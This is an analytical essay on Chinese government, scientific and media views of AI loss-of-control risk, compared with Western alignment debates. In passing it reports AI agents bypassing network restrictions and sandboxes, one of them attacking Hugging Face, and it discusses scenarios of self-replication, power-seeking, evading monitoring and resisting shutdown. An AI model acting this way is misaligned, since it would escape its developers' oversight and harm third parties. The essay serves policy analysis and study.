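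On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would hinder global AI governance and benefit nobody. According to Amar Ujala, the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's support for chip controls as part of an AI cold war, meant to give the United States a monopoly. Dong had expressed a similar suspicion a year earlier in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), an essay from Fu Ying's centre.

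Chinese officials had good reason to reject this particular offer, because controls on chips would slow China whether or not American laboratories kept their promise. That reasoning would not apply to an equal slowdown that each side could verify. President Trump raised the same objection from the American side the day before Guo spoke, saying that the United States would fall far behind China if it slowed down.

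Chinese officials acknowledged the danger. On 15 September Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the sooner people must improve measures to prevent loss of control, according to the Chinese portal ifeng (2026). Two days later Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, told ministers from Southeast Asia that AI's risks were no reason for countries to give up developing it, and that they must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. The meeting adopted the first statement as one of its points of agreement.

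Chen Yixin's article, by contrast, does not mention human extinction and is mainly about the risk that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). For a minister of state security such as Chen, *anquan* begins with the security of the Party.

Views in the press varied more than those of officials. On 19 September Caixin argued in an editorial headline that holding a firm safety bottom line was better than calling for a slowdown. But on 1 October Science and Technology Daily asked in the headline of *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) whether AI should slow down after frequent loss-of-control incidents, so an official newspaper could still raise the question.

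### Liu Shengyu on the race

On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely, and ChinaTalk has translated long passages of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and he expected that within six months to a year AI would write them as well as he could.

He kept working because he thought that even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would end his career just the same. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He described everyone in the race as fixated on destroying themselves, so he evidently did not believe that developing AI made people safe.

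Liu's reasoning is sound for one engineer, because DeepSeek would probably replace him if he resigned. It is weaker for a whole company, whose withdrawal would remove a serious competitor. It fails for an agreement that covers all the leading laboratories, because nobody would be left to carry on, so someone who races only because others do has a reason to want such an agreement.

Liu's other argument was about power. He imagined the future moving towards one of two extremes, communism or a world like the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few technology companies control most of the resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He thought the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, which was why he had stayed at DeepSeek.

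The comparison with Hitler is absurd, but the fear behind it is reasonable. A slowdown that left one company or government permanently ahead would give it enormous power, and this applies to Chinese companies too. Open release partly remedies this by spreading capability, but it cannot be undone.

The post was still online on 18 September. State-owned Yicai and other outlets covered it sympathetically. Many online comments dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism, and ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese technologists increasingly believe their American counterparts are motivated by hostility to China. This is a serious obstacle for Zeng Yi and the other scientists who want cooperation, because the engineers they would need to persuade now associate slowing down with Anthropic.

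### Gao Wen's exception

At the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Gao said that regulators should not hold back AI over one worry or another and should concentrate on making systems trustworthy, according to Free Press Journal. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks and other outlets relayed them on 3 December 2026. By then Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that their companies had slowed internal development.

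He made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. According to the Russian site 72news (2026), which relayed the same report through the news agency TASS, he said restrictions should apply *only* to such systems.

Since the foreign ministry had already rejected a slowdown, the first part of Gao's remarks is weak evidence of his private opinion. The exception is stronger evidence because it matches his earlier writing. In a 2021 paper, he, Huang and others warned of a system that designs its own rules of evolution until people can no longer understand it.

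With this exception, Gao accepts in principle that regulators may restrict a system for what it could do, before it has harmed anyone. A superintelligence of the kind Zeng fears, with a will of its own, would clearly fall under the exception. Gao and the scientists who want a prohibition therefore agree that some systems need special limits. They disagree about whether those limits should amount to a ban, and about what to do when nobody knows which kind of system a laboratory is building.

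The last disagreement is the most important. Suppose a laboratory plans a model and its tests cannot settle whether the model could change its own goals. The prohibition that Andrew Yao and Zeng signed would bar a laboratory from building a superintelligence while that was in doubt. Under Gao's rule, the answer depends on what "could" means. If it covers every model for which nobody can rule out the ability, the exception probably restricts all the most advanced models. If somebody must first demonstrate the ability, the restriction comes only after the laboratory has built the system. Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, pointed to this difficulty when he warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

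Gao's exception may already apply to existing systems. Science and Technology Daily reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after an agent exploited a flaw to bypass network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. If network restrictions count as design limits, that agent exceeded them. Gao could answer that the restrictions were part of the test environment and that the agent was still pursuing the goal its developers had given it. On that reading, his exception would not cover a system that broke out of its environment to finish its task.

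It could also miss recursive self-improvement, which took up much of the discussion in Hong Kong. A model that designs its successor can give it different goals without changing its own. The Beijing red line on replication and improvement covers this case. Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Gao could accept such a limit and still oppose a general slowdown, but he would have to extend his exception beyond systems that change themselves to laboratories that let a system build its successor.

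## Loss of control in Chinese official documents

In September 2024 a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that AI will one day obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Gao Wen's proposal two years later to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals addressed a similar risk. Reuters, which reviewed China's preparations in September 2026, calls the framework the first time China had set out an explicit scenario for future loss of control.

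The 2021 ethical norms stated that AI should always remain under human control. The 2024 drafters went further by describing how people might lose that control.

### The two versions of the framework

Two items in the 2024 scenario, self-replication and power-seeking, were also among the five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier. Self-awareness, which the scenario also includes, was not among the red lines and is much more typical of the Chinese debate. The 2021 countermeasures paper that Gao and Huang Tiejun co-wrote had named "uncontrollable autonomous consciousness" as a main source of danger.

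Including self-awareness makes the scenario easier to dismiss. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei argued in Red Flag Manuscript, a sister journal of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that AI has no independent consciousness and is ultimately a new kind of production tool, not a mysterious "digital life". An official who agreed with him might dismiss the rest of the scenario as science fiction too, even though a program can copy itself without awareness, as computer viruses do.

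The CAC released an expanded version in September 2025. In this version, loss of control could begin with a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the system would acquire resources, replicate and seek power.

A leap is dangerous partly because it gives no warning. Suppose a regulator tests a model every three months, scores it out of 100 and plans to step in at 80. If the model starts at 60 and gains 5 points between tests, it will reach 80 in a year, and the regulator will see it getting closer on three earlier tests. If it instead jumps from 60 to 90 between two tests, the regulator will see no sign of trouble until the model has already passed 80.

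The 2025 version also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website connected the principle to risks that threaten human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

Both versions of the framework are guidance, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. The new principle gives laboratories a goal but doesn't tell them when to stop training. The framework therefore creates few duties and is only slightly stronger in that respect than the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, although it describes the danger far more specifically.

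### Rules for agents

In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued firmer instructions in guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. According to Reuters, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, intervening when it happens and recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The regulators list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities.

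For example, a hospital chain's AI purchasing agent might start ordering ten times the usual quantity of a drug. The developer should be able to detect and cancel the orders, and a pharmacist should be able to overrule the agent. These protections are sensible, but this example doesn't involve an AI that outsmarts people.

The guidelines apply less well to the incident that drew Chinese attention two months later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had no user to have the final say, because they were taking a test set by their own developer.

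In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan, probably a pen name, compared the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary also makes a better point, that people could ensure every exchange with an AI was safe and still get an unsafe result, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. That is a problem for any rule about blocking improper behaviour, since each operation may look proper.

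Zhong blamed the incident partly on American policy, saying it lets the market lead and gives too little attention to safety. This explanation soon looked incomplete. Reuters reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a closed testing environment) at the UK AI Security Institute.

Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that month that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

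### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The Association launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its backers presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in November 2023. MIRI dates the Association's founding to June 2025, but that is when Singer and colleagues published their study of it, which describes the Paris launch.

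The body's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Development comes before safety in the Chinese name and after it in the English one. "Network" is more accurate than "association", because the founders linked existing institutions rather than creating a new agency.

Singer and colleagues trace its origins to Chinese scientists who had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, and to the summit at Bletchley Park in England where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. The first sign that China might set up its own came in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) were enthusiastic about the idea. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and websites appeared for a purported Chinese safety institute.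 Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June. In a speech at the United Nations in September, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", five months before the body of that name appeared in Paris.

The network structure meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. The members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that has had little to do with AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or may represent the interests of development among the many people concerned with safety.

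Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among the Association's leaders. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Fu Ying published a newspaper article about the launch and appears to be closely connected to the Association, though she is not on its website.

The Association can represent China in talks with foreign institutes and advise the government. As of mid-2025, it did not seem equipped to test models itself, and it had no power over developers. Some of its members test models for problems ranging from politically embarrassing answers to help with dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests sometimes unclear. If a member found that a new Chinese model could escape its sandbox, the Association could tell ministers and foreign colleagues, but it could not block the model's release.

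The Chinese scientists kept catastrophic risk as a core concern. When France and India announced their own institutes a month before the Paris launch, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

The Party leadership was slower to address the subject. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the Party's course for several years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore.

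Xi was much more direct on 17 July 2026, in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Safety was the second of his four points, and openness and innovation was the first.

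Early warning works against a danger that grows gradually, but it would do little against the sudden leap that the CAC's drafters had described ten months earlier. In that case, only the emergency response would be left.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published the next day, shows that close observers read the speech differently. Jordan Schneider suspected it was a performance for foreigners. He compared it to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, in which Xi presented himself as a counterweight to American tariffs, though he later used economic coercion against South Korea, Japan and Australia. Irene Zhang thought there were recent signs of real concern. A month earlier, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the state planning commission, had paraphrased Xi as wanting to control risks, strengthen prevention and explore international cooperation on supervising AI. Another contributor pointed out that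 Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, apparently without close scrutiny.

Xi was speaking at an international conference that the Chinese government uses for diplomacy, which supports Schneider's view. But a week later Zhong repeated Xi's line to Chinese readers, along with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because nobody gave it another goal. This supports Zhang's view, since none of it was necessary to impress foreigners. Xi spoke before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so he was not reacting to that admission.

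People can also disagree about whose control Xi had in mind. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, an article in the French journal Le Grand Continent, Puel (2026) sees China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. On this reading, a system that helped dissidents organise would be as alarming as one that nobody could control.

If anything, Puel's reading makes Xi's warning more believable. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would also escape the Party's, so leaders who value control above most things have a selfish reason to fear it. They would disagree with Zeng Yi about the remedy. The Party would be satisfied with a machine that did exactly what officials told it, but Zeng hopes for one with moral motives of its own, which might refuse their orders.

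### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion". According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warns that in such an event AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

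The November article was new mostly because of where it appeared. Party officials are expected to study *Qiushi*, and few of them would read a technical framework. Similar language had appeared earlier. In 2025 the CAC's drafters had written about a sudden leap, and the interpretation on the CAC's website had mentioned human survival. In January 2026 *People's Daily* had printed a conversation in which Zeng Yi explained the dangers of superintelligence, though readers could take his views as one scientist's opinions.

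The article may instead express the journal's own view and mark no change of policy. *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches, but it also prints essays that don't commit anyone else in the leadership to their views. Unlike a Central Committee decision, an essay doesn't tell officials what to do, and this one didn't call for slowing down.

Both readings could be right, since an article can be the strongest warning so far and still change nothing. The better test is whether the warning appears in a binding document, such as the AI legislation that Sun Xiaobo said China was researching. Until then, the article is weaker evidence of what the leadership wants than Xi's speech and the Third Plenum decision, but stronger evidence than Zhong's commentary on the journal's website.

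There is a smaller dispute about how to translate 智能爆发. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could describe any period of rapid progress, such as a year with many new models. But that reading is difficult to reconcile with a warning about human survival.

Chinese companies are meanwhile advertising something close to what the journal warns about. The same post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the 2024 red line against systems that can improve themselves without human approval and assistance. The slogan may overstate what the engineers intend, but if "fully" is literal, it is hard to see how humans would assist. Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to have begun taking AGI seriously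 but not superintelligence, which would explain why they can talk this way without alarm.

### Nuclear weapons and the talks with Washington

Human control has a more definite meaning in military matters. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached an understanding that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but it is not backed by a treaty or inspections.

It also leaves a lot open. For example, an AI system could warn an officer of incoming missiles, recommend a launch and leave him five minutes to decide. If he gave the order, a person would have made the decision, but with almost no basis for disagreeing with the machine.

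The two governments discussed AI again several times in 2026. At Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May, the American side brought a proposal for an AI safety dialogue, which ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* describes as the Americans' only real leverage in an otherwise empty meeting. Axios reported that after more talks in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In the American account, both sides had agreed to that term. China's statement, according to The Express Tribune, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

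Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, jacquesthibs notes, so nearly everything known about the agreement comes from the American side.

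Bessent's formula covers far more than the 2024 understanding, since it refers to military decisions in general. It is also weaker, because people can be involved in a decision without controlling it. A commander who takes ten minutes to approve 200 targets chosen by an AI system, for example, has three seconds for each and can hardly be said to control the decision.

### Which steps came from the scientists?

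| Step | Link to the scientists | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Xue Lan chaired the committee that wrote them | Traceable |
| Third Plenum goal, July 2024 | Scientists were raising the subject at the time | Coincides |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Overlaps with the red lines that scientists had shown to officials | Plausible |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Fu Ying's centre had long discussed AI and security with American think tanks | Plausible |
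| The Association, 2025 | Yao, Xue and Zeng helped to build it and lead it | Traceable |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | None known | Coincides |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Several of the scientists advise the government | Plausible |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Similar ideas to the 2021 countermeasures paper | Plausible |

The wording the framework shares with Yao and Zeng is weak evidence that they influenced it. By 2024, Western researchers had been writing about self-replication and power-seeking for years, so the drafters could have learned about both from other sources. The mention of self-awareness is slightly stronger evidence of Chinese sources, but the idea is also common in films about robots.

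The Third Plenum's decision came a month after the BAAI conference, but the panel there was probably too late to affect it, because the Party drafts such texts over many months. According to Singer and colleagues, a senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote in People's Daily soon afterwards that meeting the goal required research on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". The idea had evidently spread beyond the scientists by then, so it is harder to credit any one of them with what came later.

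Scientists' influence would matter most in the case of Xi's speech. Singer and colleagues took a speech he gave in 2025 as a sign that the Association's scientists might be shaping the leadership's thinking. That is a reasonable guess, because Xi has praised Yao in a public letter and Gao led the Politburo's 2018 session on AI. But by July 2026 leaders had other reasons for concern, including American models whose hacking ability worried Chinese security officials.

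If the scientists did influence the leadership, their advice may not have been neutral. A ChinaTalk contributor remarked that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government on advanced AI also has "a horse in the AI race". Gao, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen have all led laboratories that depend on state support. Such advisers lose little by recommending monitoring, principles and an international association. They have less reason to press for more demanding measures, such as spending a third of research budgets on safety or prohibiting superintelligence, neither of which the state has adopted.

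## Comparison with Western alignment concerns

In the West, too, some of the people who warn about superintelligence run companies trying to build it. "Western" is a loose label. Logogram points out that the leading laboratories and safety groups cluster in the United States and Britain, with some in Canada and Europe, and that their staff often move between countries. On most points, people on each side disagree with each other about as much as with the other side.

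| Point | In China | In the West |
|---|---|---|
| How soon, how suddenly | Huang Tiejun: machines that match people around 2045. Tang Jie of Z.ai: self-improvement is a critical route to AGI | Jack Clark of Anthropic: AI will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028. Peter Bentley of University College London: "nonsense" |
| Source of danger | Zhang Bo: a machine with a will of its own. Chen Yixin: deepfakes and influence operations | Nick Bostrom: a capable system with the wrong goals. Yoshua Bengio: that, and people who use AI for attacks |
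| Aim | Zhou Bowen: systems that people can verify. Zeng Yi: mutual adaptation | Alexandr Wang of Meta: people keep running society. Geoffrey Hinton: AI that cares for people |
| Remedy | Gao Wen: limits only on systems that could rewrite their goals. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao: prohibition | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI: compulsory standards and outside auditors. Max Tegmark: prohibition |
| How closely argued | Some direct exchanges, such as Zhou Zhihua's with Huang in 2018 | Long public disputes, many of them online |

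### How soon, and how suddenly

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Some people expect a "fast take-off" after that, in which AI systems building their own successors soon produce a superintelligence. The article predicts that progress will be slower at first, because building a model takes many kinds of specialist work and AI does some of them badly. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would be only ten times faster.

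Many Chinese scientists expect a slower self-improvement loop because they think it has to run through the physical world. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* traces this idea through statements by company heads and academics. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes giving a "brain" hands and feet, then using the results of its actions to retrain it. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that stored data can't close the loop because it contains only what people have already expressed. Zhang Bo expects AI to learn first from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical one. Andrew Yao also thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but expects large models to remain the foundation.

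A robot that needs 30 seconds to try opening a door can make at most 2,880 attempts a day. A hundred robots could make 288,000, but they would have to be built first. If the loop depends on robots, regulators will get more warning than they would before the sudden "leap" that the Cyberspace Administration's drafters described in 2025.

Qian suspects the theory is also convenient for Chinese companies. They are short of advanced chips but close to many factories, so they have reason to hope that robots matter more than computing power. She thinks American views are convenient in the same way. A theory's popularity in the country that would benefit from it is poor evidence that it is right, though convenience doesn't disprove either theory.

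### What Chinese laboratory leaders said about self-improvement in 2026

Chinese laboratories were automating their own work before their leaders said much about it. In February 2026 MiniMax, a Shanghai company, claimed that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. Anthropic claimed a slightly higher share for May. These self-reported figures do not measure how much of the research AI was doing, since choosing an experiment can matter more than writing the code for it.

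Qian adds that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, had reported in September 2025 that its system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement". She doesn't think either was hiding anything, because coding agents are useful whatever their makers believe about AGI.

In 2026 the ambition became more explicit. Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting that showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was determined to build AGI. On 10 September researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen's Shanghai laboratory and elsewhere posted a paper called "The Last AI Built by Humans".

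CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a paper in which AI gradually takes over its own improvement. In the first stage, AI carries out improvement procedures designed by engineers. In the second, it chooses how to improve itself. In later stages it works out what information or experience it needs, and in the last it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond one task and is passed on to the AI's successors, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify.

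The researchers want verified testing environments to let developers check each update before deploying it, but they give no timetable. They also admit that the cost of building and testing successors could exceed the benefit, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. Bentley told the same outlet that a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in real settings.

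The last stage the paper describes is hard to reconcile with the scientists' 2024 red line on self-improvement. The Shanghai laboratory co-hosted the 2025 meeting of the scientists who set that red line. But the paper describes a possible future and doesn't commit the laboratory to building it.

On 13 September Z.ai said that about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system". In November its co-founder Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and said it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, similarly strongly expects self-improvement and urges extreme caution, according to Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows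 signs of self-improvement*. Both men signed the 2025 call for red lines, although their companies are competing to build self-improving AI first.

### Wrong goals, consciousness or misuse

Chinese scientists took much of their account of wrong goals from Bostrom, including the treacherous turn. Many of them also bring in consciousness, which plays little part in most Western alignment research. This difference is smaller if Logogram is right that Zhang Bo fears independent planning more than inner experience. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a similar danger. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, it says people could lose control if future systems learned to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist being shut down. The report adds that today's systems can't do these things well enough for that to happen, and that experts disagree about how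 likely it is.

Pachocki says that developers grow large models more than they design them, and can understand individual mechanisms but not explain the whole model. Zhang made nearly the same complaint about neural networks in 2022, when he said that people had already lost control of rudimentary machines.

Chinese officials have mostly worried about misuse and disorder. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), an opinion article by a specialist on Chinese technology, lists deepfakes of leaders, emotional dependence on chatbots, "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. Some of these are not alignment problems in Bostrom's sense. A chatbot that accurately tells a user what happened in Tiananmen Square is doing what the user asked, and conflicts only with what the censor wants.

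### Control or mutual adaptation

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His position sounds closer to that of Xi Jinping, who wants AI under human control at all times, than to that of Zeng, who expects a superintelligence to have a say. Zeng's view is closer to Hinton's than to the Chinese government's.

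Wang and Xi disagree about which humans should control AI. Wang wants a future in which "all humans have greater agency". The Party could keep AI under human control while giving most people less say over their lives. This disagreement is political, so even a perfect solution to the technical problem would not settle it.

### Auditors, state standards and treaties

Pachocki thinks companies' voluntary commitments may have to become compulsory standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved. Chinese companies already face compulsory checks before release, but these mostly cover other dangers.

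Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI in Beijing, said in *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test it for 31 risks and let the internet regulator try it. On one set of questions, at least 96 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. According to Tse, regulators at first wanted almost perfect truthfulness, but relaxed this after companies said it was technically impossible.

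A 96 per cent standard lets a model fail 40 questions in 1,000. That may be tolerable for awkward answers about history, but it would be far too lax for questions about making a nerve agent, where one good answer could be enough to cause harm. Companies have no legal duty to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The registration rules also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research, so they would miss a self-improving system that was never released.

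American companies publish more about their testing than Chinese developers, who answer more to the state. Only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, by Concordia's count. Neither country's arrangement gives an outsider the power to stop a dangerous training run. Treaties could, but their supporters in both countries are mainly scientists and a few politicians, such as Bernie Sanders.

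### How closely the arguments have been argued out

Logogram finds the views of Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo broadly reasonable, but in places "fuzzy or not fully thought-through". The writer has the impression that the three scientists haven't faced the kind of hostile debate found on LessWrong, the American forum where many alignment ideas began. The 2021 countermeasures paper supports this, since an opponent would quickly have noticed its contradictions.

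The criticism fits Zhou Zhihua less well, since Huang published a reply to Zhou's case against strong AI. Some of the Chinese work is also more testable than much Western writing. Zeng's group built its empathetic agents and measured how often they helped, so a critic can identify exactly which experiment is missing.

Tse finds Chinese discussion less polarised than American discussion, which runs from calls for an immediate pause to calls to develop AI at full speed. This may also mean that fewer people in China set out to prove a colleague wrong. Yao Shunyu of Tencent complained of something similar in technical research in January 2026, saying that Chinese researchers still prefer safer problems and that too few will bet on an unproven idea, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

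Politics further narrows the range of concerns that scientists in China can safely raise. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, reports that public criticism of state surveillance has become rare because of reprisals. Scientists can debate whether a superintelligence would treat people well, but it is much riskier for them to debate whether the Party would do so if it controlled one.

A long debate can distort how people interpret new evidence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every incident and every solved maths problem into a story about AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He says the safety researchers reached their conclusion long ago, but he doesn't say they are wrong. People who have defended a position for years usually have better answers to objections, but they are also less likely to change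 their minds.

### "No parallel conversation"

Thomas Mahnken, the head of a Washington think tank, suspected that China had "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks, so he worried less about the risks than that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over them and go too slowly. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar claim about a Chinese AI guideline. "No one in China is talking about it," it says, because people were too busy comparing Baidu's chatbot with ChatGPT.

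This was plainly wrong about extreme risks by the time Mahnken spoke in June 2025. Ten months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had reported a significant shift in how China's AI community discussed safety. Tse's organisation counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several papers on AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* covers more than 60 mainland media items about four recent Western essays and finds most of the summaries urgent and credible.

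That study also found that the coverage often left out sensitive subjects such as competition with the United States and control by the Communist Party. Mahnken's full phrase was "about all the risks", and on that narrower point he was partly right. Chinese readers can find fairly detailed arguments about extinction, but much less about the danger that a government could use AI to make its own rule permanent.

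### Does take-off seem too distant to worry about?

Chan says existential risk is not central to Chinese policymaking or part of Chinese tech culture. He thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies, which have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, believe the take-off moment is "technologically a long way off". He says policymakers seem to agree, so he asks why they would accept a slowdown when they see no crisis coming.

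Chan was largely right about priorities. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes exploring paths to AGI, but Qian notes that AGI doesn't appear in its executive summary. Chan was less accurate in saying that company founders don't issue such warnings. Tang Jie and Zhang Peng have each signed statements calling for red lines, and Tang warned about self-improvement six weeks after the article appeared. Chan himself mentions that a senior official at the internet regulator had warned of "extreme loss of control". An update to the regulator's safety framework that September included some of Silicon Valley's fears about self-improving systems, and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion followed in November.

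A bigger problem with his explanation is that industry leaders in both countries put the best Chinese model only months behind the best American one, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap*. When Elon Musk predicted that China wouldn't match Anthropic's top model until early 2027, Tang replied, "Won't take that long." If Clark is right about 2028 and China really is months behind, take-off is not far off for China either. Chinese companies could consistently believe that the gap is small and take-off is distant only if they thought Clark was wrong about America too, or expected the gap to widen sharply.

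Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics offered Thompson another explanation. He thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. On that view, they would be fairly calm even if take-off were close. This plan is risky because a laboratory can copy a published training method but not another company's monitoring staff or security.

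If Chan's explanation is right, Chinese concern should rise as self-improvement gets closer, and if Chorzempa's is right, it should rise when American safety work visibly fails. In 2026 companies reported faster automation of research and American AI agents broke out of their tests, so that year's events don't show which explanation is right.

### The cultural explanation

Lily Kuo of the New York Times reported in September 2026 that many people in China find warnings of an AI apocalypse remote and Western. In her article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), she imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible.

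One of her sources is Liang Fang, who heads AI safety at Concordia. According to two Russian-language reports, Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026) and Minval's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, Liang points to the traditional idea of the "unity of heaven and humanity". In this view everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see technology as a companion and not a destroyer. Minval's report contrasts this with the Western story of Frankenstein. An essay in Noema suggests that Daoist and Buddhist ideas about constant change may also make people less alarmed.

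These traditional ideas appear in the Chinese debate and help explain why Zeng talks about harmony and symbiosis. They are much worse at explaining how alarmed people are, because the traditions are more than a thousand years old and the discussion of catastrophic risk changed within about two years. Zeng cites a Confucian philosopher and has also called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

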